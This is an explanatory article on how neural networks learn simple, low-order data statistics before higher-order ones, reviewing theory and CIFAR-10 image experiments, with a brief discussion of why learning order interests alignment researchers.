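# The order in which neural networks learn: simple statistics first, and what this means for AI alignment

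## What does it mean to learn simple statistics first?

Neural networks, the programs behind modern image recognition and chatbots, learn gradually, through thousands or millions of small adjustments, and in a fairly regular order. Early in training they tend to rely on simple statistics of their data, such as the average colour of the pictures in a category or how common each word is. Later they learn patterns that depend on many pixels or words at once. Researchers call this tendency the distributional simplicity bias. It interests people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, because the behaviours they worry about also arise at some point during training.

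### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and outputs another list, such as a probability for each of ten categories. Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer, so it is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, 2.30 for a probability of 0.1, and zero for a probability of 1.

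Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At each step the training program works out the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly, and then moves every parameter a little way downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset, which takes far less computation. Its update rule has no term for the simplicity of a pattern, so any order in which a network learns simple and complicated patterns must come from how the rule interacts with the data and the network. A series expansion of the loss partly explains how such an order can arise.

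Language models are pretrained on a very large body of text through next-token prediction, where tokens are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. The pretrained model continues text fluently but does not behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, often in three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it practises tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

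Studying the order of learning requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Much of the research on language models uses the checkpoints of Pythia, an open family of models from the research group EleutherAI that range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. These checkpoints are closer together early in training, which is useful because a lot happens in the first few hundred steps. The smaller models also have repeat runs from different random starting points, so researchers can check whether an order recurs or was an accident of one run.

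### Averages, correlations and beyond

The order of a statistic is the number of input components (pixels, tokens) that one has to consider together to compute it. Suppose a dataset has 100 images of two pixels each, and every pixel is either 0 (black) or 1 (white). In 80 images both pixels are white, and in the other 20 both are black. The left and right pixels each have an average of 0.8. These averages are first-order statistics, because computing each one requires only one pixel. The average of the left pixel times the right is a second-order statistic, because it requires both. The product is 1 only when both pixels are white, so its average is also 0.8.

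The average of a product of components is called a moment. A drawback of moments is that bright images have a high average product even when their pixels are unrelated. If each pixel in a second collection is white 80% of the time, independently of the other, the average product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, all of it due to brightness.

A cumulant is what remains of a moment once one has accounted for the lower orders. At second order it is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, better known as the covariance. (A correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.) For the first collection the covariance is 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. For the second it is zero, as it should be for pixels that vary independently. At third order the subtraction is longer. With ⟨ ⟩ for an average and a, b and c for three pixels, the cumulant is

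⟨abc⟩ − ⟨a⟩⟨bc⟩ − ⟨b⟩⟨ac⟩ − ⟨c⟩⟨ab⟩ + 2⟨a⟩⟨b⟩⟨c⟩

and it vanishes whenever one of the three pixels is independent of the other two. A Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, has no cumulants above the second. That makes it a natural stand-in for data stripped of everything except means and covariances.

"Simple" here means low-order, which is not the same as easy for a person. Most people recognise a dog at a glance, but hardly anyone could state the average brightness of the top left corner of dog photographs, even though that is a simple statistic.

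### A pattern that no single input reveals

A classifier can use a statistic only if it differs between the classes. Exclusive-or, a label that depends on whether two inputs agree, is the smallest case in which no first-order statistic differs between the classes. In a two-pixel example, the images (0,0) and (1,1) are labeled "same", (0,1) and (1,0) are labeled "different", and all four are equally common.

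| Class | Images | Average, left pixel | Average, right pixel | Average product | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | (0,0), (1,1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Different | (0,1), (1,0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |

A network that used only the averages would do no better than chance here, however long it trained, but the covariance is enough to separate the classes. The same construction works for higher-order statistics. If there are three pixels and the label is whether the number of white pixels is odd or even, the two classes have the same averages and pairwise covariances. They differ only in the third-order cumulant, which is +1/8 for odd and −1/8 for even.

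Language has patterns like this. "Good" and "not bad" are praise, while "bad" and "not good" are complaints. If the four phrases were equally common, "good" and "not" would each occur as often in complaints as in praise. The judgment is compositional, meaning that it depends on how the words combine rather than on any single word. In real reviews, though, "good" appears more often in praise. That makes it a surface cue, a single word or short phrase that correlates with the label whatever its context, and a model that relied on it would be right most of the time.

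### Counting words

The statistics of text are usually counts of n-grams. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens (a unigram is one token, a bigram two, a trigram three), and an n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. Here is a corpus of four sentences, in which every word is one token:

- the cat sat
- the cat ran
- the dog sat
- a dog ran

The corpus has twelve words and two of them are "cat", so the unigram probability of "cat" is 2/12, or 1/6. The word "the" occurs three times and "cat" follows it twice, so the bigram probability of "cat" after "the" is 2/3. When "cat" does follow "the", the unigram model has a loss of 1.79 and the bigram model has a loss of 0.41. After "dog", a bigram model can do no better than give "sat" and "ran" equal probability. A trigram model can predict which one comes next because it also uses the word before "dog", and in this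 corpus "sat" always follows "the dog" and "ran" always follows "a dog".

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) proves that word counts are the same kind of object as pixel averages. The proof first encodes text as zeros and ones. If the vocabulary is just "apple" and "pear", each position in the text gets two slots, one per word, with a 1 in the slot for the word that appears there and a 0 in the other. "Apple apple pear" becomes (1,0, 1,0, 0,1). Multiplying the slot for "the first word is pear" by the slot for "the third word is apple" gives 1 only when both statements are true, so the average of this product over many texts is the probability that both are true. Averages of slots or their products are called moments, and the moments of the encoded text are exactly the probabilities that particular words appear at particular positions.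 The theorem covers both adjacent and separated words, but the experiments used only consecutive words because including separated ones would have taken too much memory.

"Averages before correlations" in images and "single words before word pairs" in text are therefore one claim about two kinds of data.

### The conjecture

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) named the claim in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*. They conjectured that any parametric model that learns a classification task through SGD "discriminates its inputs using increasingly higher-order input statistics as training progresses".

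*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) gave evidence for an older claim, that the function a network computes starts simple and becomes more complex. In its experiments, a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, could account for almost all of the network's early progress. The distributional claim is about the data that shape the function. The network can come to use more complex statistics of the data even while its function stays simple. Refinetti and colleagues trained a single artificial neuron whose decision boundary stayed a straight line throughout, while the statistics that set its direction progressed from class means to covariances to higher cumulants.

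Belrose and colleagues proposed two tests for whether a network "uses" statistics only up to some order k. If it does, it should classify pictures of class A as class B once they are edited so that their statistics up to order k match those of B. Its performance also should not suffer when all the information above order k is erased from the data. Because both tests change the data and look at the output, they give evidence about what the model relies on, which is more informative than knowing what its predictions resemble.

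The original statement of the idea covers only classification. Next-token prediction is close to classification, with each token as a category, and Belrose and colleagues extended the idea to language models. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) reports the same order in networks that learn to remove noise from images. The idea is still a conjecture. Refinetti and colleagues could derive the sequence for their single neuron but not even for a two-layer network, and they named how widely it holds as the main open problem. The conjecture differs from spectral bias, the tendency to fit slowly varying parts of a function first, because it orders learning by how many inputs interact rather than by frequency.

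### From statistics to behaviour

At a checkpoint, researchers can examine a network's activations, the lists of intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, as well as the inputs and outputs themselves. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations to test whether some property, such as whether a sentence is true, can be read from them. A direction is a vector in the space of activations that tracks a property of the model's output, or changes that property when added or removed. To find a direction for refusal, researchers can take the average activations on requests the model refuses and subtract the average on requests it answers. How far a new request's activations point along this vector then measures refusal, and adding the vector to them can push the model towards refusing.

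A probe with high accuracy establishes that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) stresses. The probe may even have picked up something else that correlates with the property, such as word frequency. If changing the activations changes the behaviour, that is better evidence of influence, though it still doesn't explain the mechanism.

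The order of learning matters for alignment because developers mostly deal with bad behaviour after pretraining. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to film crews leaving mistakes to be "fixed in post", and argues that researchers should study how a behaviour arises. It sets three increasingly difficult goals: to predict a model's properties before training ends, to intervene when training is heading towards an undesirable result, and to design training that reliably produces the desired properties. A regular order of learning would help with all three. If low-order statistics always come before high-order ones, perhaps moral judgment, refusal, character traits and signs of deception also emerge in a regular order, and developers could watch for them from checkpoint to checkpoint.

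The order in which a network learns can refer to the statistics it uses, which researchers test by altering the data; the information they can read from its activations, which they measure with probes; or its behavior. Suppose one person asks a model how to kill a frozen program and another asks how to kill a person. At an early checkpoint, the model might respond to little more than the word "kill". Later, it might take the object of the verb into account, and a probe might then separate the two requests almost perfectly. The model could still answer both, because pretraining may not have taught it to refuse.

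For any of these orders, the onset of a property is the first checkpoint at which a stated measure passes a stated threshold, so a different measure can give a different onset. Barez and colleagues describe a clear case in small networks that learn modular arithmetic (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). Such a network first memorises its training examples, and its accuracy on new ones stays near chance for a long time before rising sharply. During that time, the machinery for the general solution grows steadily inside the network. Measuring this growth would have given early warning of the rise, which test accuracy alone did not, but researchers knew what to measure only because they had first analysed the inner workings of a fully trained network.

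## Why does gradient descent pick up low-order statistics first?

The theory so far consists of proofs for single neurons and linear networks, a partial analysis of a simplified transformer, and a heuristic argument that covers almost any network. Most of these rest on the observation that, at the start of training, low-order statistics produce a sizeable gradient, while the gradient from higher-order statistics is close to zero.

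### A single neuron

Refinetti and colleagues worked out the sequence for one artificial neuron. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum, λ, through an S-shaped activation function, σ. Its task is to separate two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The first two inputs are the coordinates of a random point inside one of two rectangles, one for each class. The other inputs are Gaussian noise and carry no information about the class. A straight line can separate the rectangles perfectly, but the obvious one, which crosses midway between their centres at right angles to the line joining them, misclassifies some examples.

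The loss is (σ(λ) − y)². With very small steps, and leaving out constant factors, gradient descent changes the weights w at the rate

rate of change of w = ⟨(y − σ(λ)) σ′(λ) x⟩

where x is the list of inputs, σ′ is the slope of the curve and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over the data. (The published equation drops the minus sign of gradient descent, which this version restores.) Now write σ as a power series, β₀ + β₁λ + β₂λ² + …, and substitute it. The result is a series of terms in which x appears multiplied by higher and higher powers of λ. Since λ is itself a weighted sum of inputs, every extra power of λ brings one more input into the product. The term without λ contains averages of single inputs, the term with λ contains averages of products of two inputs, and so on. When the weights are small, λ is small too, and each term is much smaller than the one before.

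Suppose one keeps only the term without λ. The data are centred, so the overall average of every input is zero and only ⟨yx⟩ survives. This is half the difference between the two class means. Calling that difference m,

rate of change of w ∝ m

The weights grow in the direction of m, and the neuron assigns each input to the class whose mean is closer.

Adding the term with one power of λ stops the weights from growing forever. They come to rest when

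C w ∝ m

where C is the matrix of average products of pairs of inputs, taken over the whole dataset. It is not obvious how C could help to tell the classes apart, since it lumps them together. But it splits into a part that comes from the spread within the classes and a part that comes from the distance between them:

C = W/2 + m mᵀ/4

Here W is the sum of the two classes' covariance matrices. Multiplying m mᵀ by any vector gives a multiple of m, so this part affects the length of the solution and not its direction. That leaves W w ∝ m, or

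w ∝ W⁻¹ m

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classifier in statistics. The inverse of W lowers the weight on inputs that vary a lot within each class. Suppose the means of two classes differ by 1 on each of two independent Gaussian inputs, and the variance within each class is 4 for the first input and 1 for the second. The difference of means weights the inputs equally and classifies 67% of examples correctly. Fisher's discriminant gives the second input four times the weight of the first and classifies 71% correctly.

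The term with two powers of λ could bring in third-order statistics. In this dataset it adds nothing, because the rectangles are symmetric and have the same covariance. The term with three powers of λ contains averages of products of four inputs. Refinetti and colleagues reduced these averages to the fourth cumulant within the classes, K. The weights now settle where

c₁ m = c₂ W w + c₃ K(w, w, w)

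with K(w, w, w) standing for K multiplied by the weight vector three times. If the classes were Gaussian, K would be zero and the neuron would stay at Fisher's discriminant however many further terms one included. For the rectangles K is not zero, and it turns the decision boundary away from Fisher's discriminant and towards the perfect one. Using the cumulant matters, because a correction computed from the raw fourth moment does not point towards the perfect boundary.

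*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) compares this to perturbation calculations in quantum field theory, where physicists also start from a Gaussian and add higher-order corrections.

The derivation gives the resting points of the shortened equations, but not how long the neuron spends near each one. Refinetti and colleagues got the timing from a simulation of the full neuron. Its weights first lined up with m, had turned towards Fisher's discriminant by about step 8,000, and finally gave a boundary that made no errors. One can expand a large network in a similar way around its initial parameters, but in networks that learn their own features, the expansion becomes inaccurate early in training. In experiments, networks keep learning statistics in the same order long after that, so the expansion cannot be the whole explanation.

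### Expanding the loss instead

Belrose and colleagues proposed an argument that applies to networks of any shape. They expand the loss around the average input, rather than expanding the activation function around zero. For a single input x with average μ, the average loss is

⟨L(x)⟩ = L(μ) + ½ L″(μ) ⟨(x − μ)²⟩ + ⅙ L‴(μ) ⟨(x − μ)³⟩ + …

The first-derivative term vanishes because deviations from the mean average to zero. The mean still matters because it is where we evaluate the loss and its derivatives. The averages on the right are central moments, which are moments measured from the mean. With many inputs, there is a term for every combination of them. For example, the term for pixels 1 and 2 is their covariance times ∂²L/∂x₁∂x₂.

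Every term is therefore a property of the data multiplied by a property of the network. The central moment describes how the inputs vary together, and the derivative measures how strongly the loss responds to that variation. If the terms up to order k make up nearly all of the loss, changing the statistics above order k will hardly affect it.

Low orders should dominate at first because the expansion divides the terms of order n by factorials (2, 6, 24, 120 and so on for a single input). If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the moments also shrink as the order rises. For independent inputs, this shrinkage roughly offsets the growing number of combinations. But during training the derivatives become correlated with the moments, which can make the higher-order terms larger. Belrose and colleagues think it natural to suppose that second-order terms become important first, then third-order terms,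 and so on. They add that the low-order terms account for most of the initial loss, so gradient descent plausibly reduces those first, until there is little left to gain from them.

The argument makes this learning order plausible but doesn't prove it. Its weak step is the assumption that the higher derivatives of an untrained network are "reasonably well-behaved". If the nth derivative grew like 10ⁿ, the ratio 10ⁿ/n! would keep rising until the ninth order. The argument also doesn't rule out that training might increase the third-order terms before the second-order ones.

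The expansion also requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that its power series converges to the true loss over the range of the data. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged. ReLU has a corner at zero, so it has no power series there. Belrose and colleagues respond that analytic functions can approximate ReLU as closely as one likes.

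A smooth curve can closely match ReLU's values, but the more closely it follows the corner, the more sharply it has to bend and the larger its higher derivatives become. With the smooth approximation log(1 + e^(bx))/b, making b ten times larger cuts the largest error by a factor of ten, but it multiplies the second derivative at the corner by ten and the fourth by a thousand. Using a smooth approximation for ReLU therefore makes the assumption of well-behaved derivatives harder to justify.

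### Strong patterns before weak ones

Learning can proceed in stages even in a network without nonlinearities. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations for how deep linear networks train. These networks are stacks of layers that only multiply and add. The network's output is a linear function of its input, but its training is nonlinear because the weights of different layers multiply each other. The loss stays nearly flat for long periods and then drops quickly.

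The drops occur because the network learns the correlations between inputs and outputs one mode at a time, as the review chapter *Neural networks* (2023) explains. A mode is a pattern in the input paired with a pattern in the output, and its strength measures how closely the two go together. (Mathematically, the modes are the singular value decomposition of the input-output correlation matrix.)

The smallest possible example shows why stronger modes come first. Take two layers with one weight each, a and b, so that the output is abx. Training has to raise the product u = ab to the strength of the mode, s. If the two weights start out equal and x has an average square of 1, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 gives

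rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

While u is tiny, it grows at a rate proportional to both u and s, so growth starts slowly and is faster for stronger modes. Starting from u = 0.001, a mode of strength 4 gets halfway to its final value in 1.0 units of time, and a mode of strength 1 takes 3.5.

These results are exact, but they show that linear networks learn patterns in order of strength, not in order of how many inputs interact. With squared error, a linear network's loss depends on the inputs only through their averages and pairwise products, so the network cannot use third-order statistics. In a nonlinear network, the same mechanism would favour low-order statistics only if they were also the stronger patterns in the data.

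### A layer that has to wait

Transformers, the networks behind chatbots, combine information from different tokens in layers called attention. Normally, the text determines how much each token contributes. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simpler version, factored attention, in which the contributions are learned numbers that stay the same for every text.

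They stacked two such layers, squared the output of the first, and let the original tokens bypass it. The task was to predict a hidden token x₀ from the others. If each token is a single number, the model is

prediction = Σⱼ Bⱼ (xⱼ + sⱼ²), with sⱼ = Σₖ Aⱼₖ xₖ

where A holds the weights of the first layer and B those of the second. The part with xⱼ relates the hidden token to one other token at a time, so it can capture pairwise interactions. The part with sⱼ² contains products of two other tokens. Together with the hidden token that makes three, so three-way interactions need the first layer.

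At each step, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

- for Bⱼ: error × (xⱼ + sⱼ²)
- for Aⱼₖ: 2 × error × Bⱼ × sⱼ × xₖ

Suppose all the weights start at zero. Then sⱼ is zero and the error is x₀, so the change in Bⱼ is x₀xⱼ. Averaged over the data, this is the correlation between the hidden token and token j. The change in Aⱼₖ is zero because Bⱼ and sⱼ are both zero. So the second layer starts to learn pairwise correlations while the first layer stays at zero.

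If A is exactly zero, it stays there even after B has grown, since sⱼ is still zero. Real networks start from small random weights, so A starts near zero and can either grow or fade. For Gaussian data, Rende and colleagues show that A = 0 gives the lowest average loss, and that even the slightest penalty on large weights makes it the only stable outcome. When the data contain three-way correlations, a small A can grow at a rate proportional to its own size and to B, so the first layer can make little progress until the second has learned something.

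Rende and colleagues saw the same pattern when they simulated a three-layer network learning from generated sequences of 20 tokens with four-way interactions. The loss paused at the level of the best pairwise model, then at the level of the best three-way model, before falling further. The last layer's weights changed first, then the middle layer's, then the first layer's. The mathematical analysis covers only two layers, reduces each token to a single number and doesn't estimate how long each stage lasts. The same paper reports a similar order in standard transformers trained on text.

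### How many examples each order costs

For some simple problems, one can calculate how much longer higher orders take. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, studied a learner that must find one unknown direction v in d-dimensional space. The learner adjusts a vector w of length 1 by online SGD, which uses each example only once, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. The overlap a between w and v is the cosine of the angle between them. When d is large, a random w is almost at right angles to v, with an overlap of about 1/√d, or about 0.03 for d = 1,000.

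How hard it is to leave this starting region depends on the shape of the average loss near a = 0. If we expand the average loss in powers of a, the information exponent k is the power of the first term after the constant. With k = 4, for example, the loss near the start looks like a constant minus a multiple of a⁴. For any k, the gradient near a = 0 is proportional to aᵏ⁻¹. This factor is 1 for k = 1, whatever the overlap. At the start, it is 0.03 for k = 2 and only 0.00003 for k = 4.

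In the simplest classification tasks, k is the order of the lowest-order statistic that distinguishes the classes. The table omits constants and, for the upper bounds, some logarithmic factors.

| Information exponent k | Lowest-order difference between the classes | Examples needed | For d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mean | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | covariance | d log d | 6,900 |
| 3 | third cumulant | d² | 1 million |
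| 4 | fourth cumulant | d³ | 1 billion |

For k above 2, the learner needs about d to the power k − 1 steps. Because the gradient is weak, it would need about d to the power k/2 steps even without noise, or a million for k = 4. But each step uses a single example, and the random errors would hide such a weak signal unless the learning rate were very small. The smaller learning rate raises the number of steps from a million to a billion.

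Ben Arous and colleagues proved that this many examples are enough and that, for suitably small learning rates, training fails with far fewer. They also showed that for k of 2 or more, the initial search uses nearly all the examples. Once the overlap is no longer tiny, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to finish, whatever the exponent. In simulations that started from an overlap of 0.5, training converged rapidly for both k = 2 and k = 3.

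The exponent k depends on the easiest component of a problem, even if a harder one is also present. For example, if the learner has to recover the weights of a neuron whose activation function is x³, k is 1, because x³ contains a linear component for Gaussian inputs. Changing the function to x³ − 3x removes that component and raises k to 3.

The billion in the table depends on the learning method as well as the statistic. *Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) points out that smoothing the loss can reduce the number of samples needed to about d to the power k/2, which for k = 4 is again a million.

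### When patterns occur together

Image classifiers begin to use more than means and covariances after seeing thousands of pictures. Taken at face value, the numbers above would require billions, which would make higher-order statistics almost unlearnable. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and the cube of 3,072 is about 29 billion. Bardone and Goldt offer the explanation that low-order and high-order patterns tend to occur together in real data.

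To test this, Bardone and Goldt built an artificial dataset with two classes. One class is pure Gaussian noise. In the other, every example also contains a random amount of a pattern u and a random amount, positive or negative, of a pattern v. In a photograph, u might be a broad change from light to dark and v a local edge. The two amounts are latent variables, meaning quantities that shape the data without being part of it. The amount of u raises the variance in that direction, so u is visible in the covariance. Bardone and Goldt rescaled the data along v so that its variance there matches the noise. If the two amounts are independent, v affects only the fourth and higher cumulants. The full version of the dataset also gives the two classes different means.

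Let a and c be the overlaps of a neuron's weights with u and v. Near the start of training, the loss is approximately

constant − (p a² + q a c + r c⁴)

where p and r are positive. The constant q is zero if the latent variables are independent and positive if they are positively correlated. Differentiating with respect to c shows what drives the weights towards v:

q a + 4r c³

When q = 0, only the cubic term remains, and it is very small because c is very small. When q is above zero, any progress on u also moves the weights towards v.

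Bardone and Goldt proved that when the latent variables are independent, a neuron trained with a small learning rate needs at least about d³ examples to find v. If the variables are positively correlated, however weakly, about d log² d examples can be enough to find both patterns. For d = 1,000, that is roughly 48,000 examples instead of a billion. However, the two results use different learning rates. At a single small learning rate for which both hold, the figures are about 48 million and a billion. The speed-up requires the amounts of the two patterns to be correlated, and tilting v towards u is not enough to produce it.

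Correlation between the latent variables makes v visible in the covariance, which helps the network find v and then start using higher-order statistics much sooner. To check that the network wasn't still using only second-order statistics, Bardone and Goldt tested two-layer networks on Gaussian data with the same means and covariances as the original data. A network that uses only means and covariances should do equally well on both. The results diverged after about 10,000 steps with correlated latent variables, compared with more than a million with independent ones.

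This explanation makes the theory more realistic but weakens the case for a strict order. When the latent variables are correlated, enough examples to learn the low-order pattern are also enough, up to a constant factor, to learn the high-order one. The network may still learn low-order statistics first, but the theorem no longer implies a long gap before it learns high-order ones.

The proofs cover a single neuron, leave out the difference in means, and describe only the initial search. The fast result also requires the starting weights' overlaps with u and v to have the same sign, which happens in half of random starts. The wide two-layer networks did not have this difficulty, but the evidence for them comes from simulations.

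### Learning without labels

*A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, from March 2026, extends the argument to networks that learn to remove noise from data. This task has no class labels, so the order cannot be specific to classification. The theory uses the same two patterns, u in the covariance and v in the fourth cumulant. A one-neuron denoiser finds u after a number of examples nearly proportional to d. To find v, it needs at least about d³ examples if the latent variables are independent, but again only a number nearly proportional to d if they are positively correlated and the starting signs match.

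The paper defines a diffusion information exponent, which is the lowest order of statistic that is both present in the data and usable by the network, given its activation function and loss. If the activation function cannot use the lowest-order statistic in the data, the exponent is higher and learning takes longer.

The proofs assume that the neuron's weights are rescaled to length 1 after every step, which ordinary training does not do. Without the rescaling, many activation functions cause the weights to shrink towards zero, and the neuron never learns v. This happens even with the activation function that could achieve the lowest possible loss. In simulations, wide two-layer networks trained with Adam, a common variant of SGD, avoided this problem with some of these functions, while the weights of narrow ones stayed near zero. The theorems do not cover such networks, so the sample counts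 they give are at best a qualitative guide to full-size diffusion models.

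## What do experiments on images show?

To test whether full-size networks learn in the order the theory suggests, researchers have to control which statistics a picture contains. They can alter either the training pictures or the test pictures. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 × 32 pixels.

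### Training on imitations

Refinetti and colleagues built "clones" of CIFAR-10, which are imitation datasets that keep some of its statistics and lose the rest. They trained the same network on each clone and tested it on real photographs. If a network trained on a clone with only the right means and covariances does as well on real photographs as a normally trained one up to some point in training, then means and covariances are enough to explain the normal network's accuracy up to that point.

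One clone consists of samples from ten Gaussians, one for each class. Refinetti and colleagues fitted the Gaussians one colour channel at a time, so the clone keeps the covariance between two red pixel values but not between a red and a blue one. The next clone would ideally have had the same third-order cumulants as the real images and no higher ones, but no such distribution exists, because a distribution with any nonzero cumulants beyond the second has infinitely many.

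The other clones therefore came from image generators. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Ordinary GANs made attractive pictures with the wrong covariances, and sometimes the wrong means. A variant, the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), approximately matched both. The most realistic clone, cifar5m, consists of pictures generated by a diffusion model and labelled by an image classifier.

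The table gives the results for ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier that saw 128 pictures per step.

| Training data | Statistics it keeps | Matches normal training for about | Passes over the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clone | mean and covariance of each class | 50 steps | 0.13 |
| WGAN clone | the same, plus some higher-order ones | 1,000 steps | 2.6 |
| cifar5m | more of the higher-order ones | 2,000 steps | 5.1 |

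Training lasted 200 passes, or about 78,000 steps, so even the longest match covers less than 3% of it.

Four other networks, including a vision transformer, also learned simpler statistics first. However, a two-layer network eventually did better on real photographs after training on the Gaussian clone than after training on the more realistic WGAN clone.

Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 that had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and so started with large, correlated weights. It learned faster but in the same order. This is evidence against the idea that random starting weights cause the order. They could do so because a layer with random weights adds up many unrelated contributions, and such sums tend to look Gaussian whatever the inputs, which could hide higher-order statistics at first.

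The results were less clear on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes with 500 training pictures each. Training on the Gaussian clone matched normal training at first for the two smallest networks, but diverged from it very early for the deeper ones. If the deeper networks go through a stage of using only means and covariances, it is short.

Equal accuracy is also only limited evidence that two networks have learned the same thing. Two networks that each classify 40% of the test photographs correctly could be right about entirely different photographs. Refinetti and colleagues called for finer measures. In one of their experiments, they merged the ten classes into two groups and made two clones, one from two Gaussians and one from ten. The ten-Gaussian clone is closer to the real data. It also has higher-order cumulants that the other lacks, because a mixture of different Gaussians is not itself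 Gaussian. Yet LeNet, a small convolutional network, matched the accuracy of normal training for equally long on either clone, so accuracy alone could not show which clone better described what the network had learned.

The clones also give little evidence that the network learns each order in a separate stage. The WGAN and cifar5m pictures probably differ in their third-order cumulants. If the network had begun to use all of these at step 50, the accuracies from training on the two clones should soon have diverged. They stayed close for much longer, which suggests that only part of the higher-order information mattered at that stage.

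The experiment shows that ResNet18 did not need higher-order statistics to reach the accuracy it did in its first 50 steps on CIFAR-10, though the normally trained network may already have been using some.

### Giving one class the statistics of another

Belrose and colleagues reversed the design by training on real photographs and testing on altered ones. This let them examine an ordinary network directly, instead of inferring what it uses from how a network trained on different data performs. They applied the two tests described earlier: grafting the low-order statistics of one class onto pictures of another, and deleting all statistics above a given order. Their main networks were ConvNeXt V2, which is convolutional, and Swin Transformer V2. They trained for 65,536 steps, with 128 pictures per step.

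Grafting should change a picture no more than necessary. Optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost, provides a way to do this. Suppose a certain pixel has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in pictures of planes, and an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in pictures of cats. A plane picture with a value of 0.7 there is one standard deviation above average. Its new value is one standard deviation above the cat average, or 0.6. To change all the pixels and their covariances together, the method uses

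x′ = A(x − m₁) + m₂

A = C₁^(−1/2) (C₁^(1/2) C₂ C₁^(1/2))^(1/2) C₁^(−1/2)

where m₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance matrix of the original class, and m₂ and C₂ are those of the target class. With a single pixel, A is just the ratio of the standard deviations. As a group, the edited planes have the mean and covariance of cats, and the average squared change is as small as possible.

A simpler edit changes mainly the first-order statistics. If a pixel is brighter than the same pixel in 70% of dog pictures, the edit gives it a value brighter than the same pixel in 70% of goldfish pictures. A Pekinese edited this way is still obviously a dog, but its fur is slightly redder and the grass around it is a little darker.

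The score is the percentage of edited pictures that the network assigns to the target class. Random guessing would score 10%, and an edit with no effect would score even lower, because a good classifier would usually choose the original class. With the simpler edit, networks tended to choose the target class between roughly steps 16 and 4,096, most often around step 512. When the edit included covariances, ConvNeXt's score peaked at over 40% after 1,024 steps. Later in training, the networks became much less sensitive to these edits.

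Changing the statistics changed the network's answers, so the agreement between its early decisions and what low-order statistics would predict is not a coincidence. But even at its peak, the edit produced the target label for just over 40% of the pictures. Multiplying pictures by a matrix also changes their higher cumulants, so the edit is not purely low-order.

The peak at step 1,024 is compatible with the Gaussian clone matching normal training for 50 steps. The two numbers measure different things, and a network can start to benefit from higher-order statistics while its sensitivity to low-order ones is still growing. The networks and training settings also differed. Belrose and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, which slows early learning.

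### Deleting everything else

For the deletion test, Belrose and colleagues generated images that have the right low-order statistics but are otherwise as random as possible. To do this, they used the maximum-entropy distribution with a given mean and covariance, which is a Gaussian if pixels can take any value.

Real pixel values lie between 0 and 255, however, and a network might quickly learn to detect values outside that range. A second version therefore keeps the pixels within it. No formula for this distribution is known, so a program adjusts a set of pictures by gradient descent until their statistics are right, while keeping the pictures as spread out as possible. The same method can match third-order statistics, but it needs far more computing resources. For colour pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, the full table of third-order statistics would fill nearly eight terabytes, so the program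 works on one slice at a time. A first-order version draws each pixel independently from the values it takes in its class.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first-order pictures peaked earliest and at the lowest level. Accuracy on the second-order pictures, which look nothing like planes or cats to a person, peaked later and higher. On some datasets, some networks early in training even classified the independent-pixel pictures more accurately than real ones, so removing the higher-order structure had made the task easier for them.

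By the end of training, accuracy on the altered pictures had often fallen below 10%. This shows that averages and covariances alone were no longer enough to determine the networks' answers, but the networks may still have used them. For example, a fully trained network may still use the blue of the sky to recognise a plane, while also requiring something shaped like a plane.

The fall was small on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. This is probably because means and covariances are enough to produce realistic pictures of these simple objects. The generated MNIST digits are legible, so a network that has learned to recognise shapes can still classify them.

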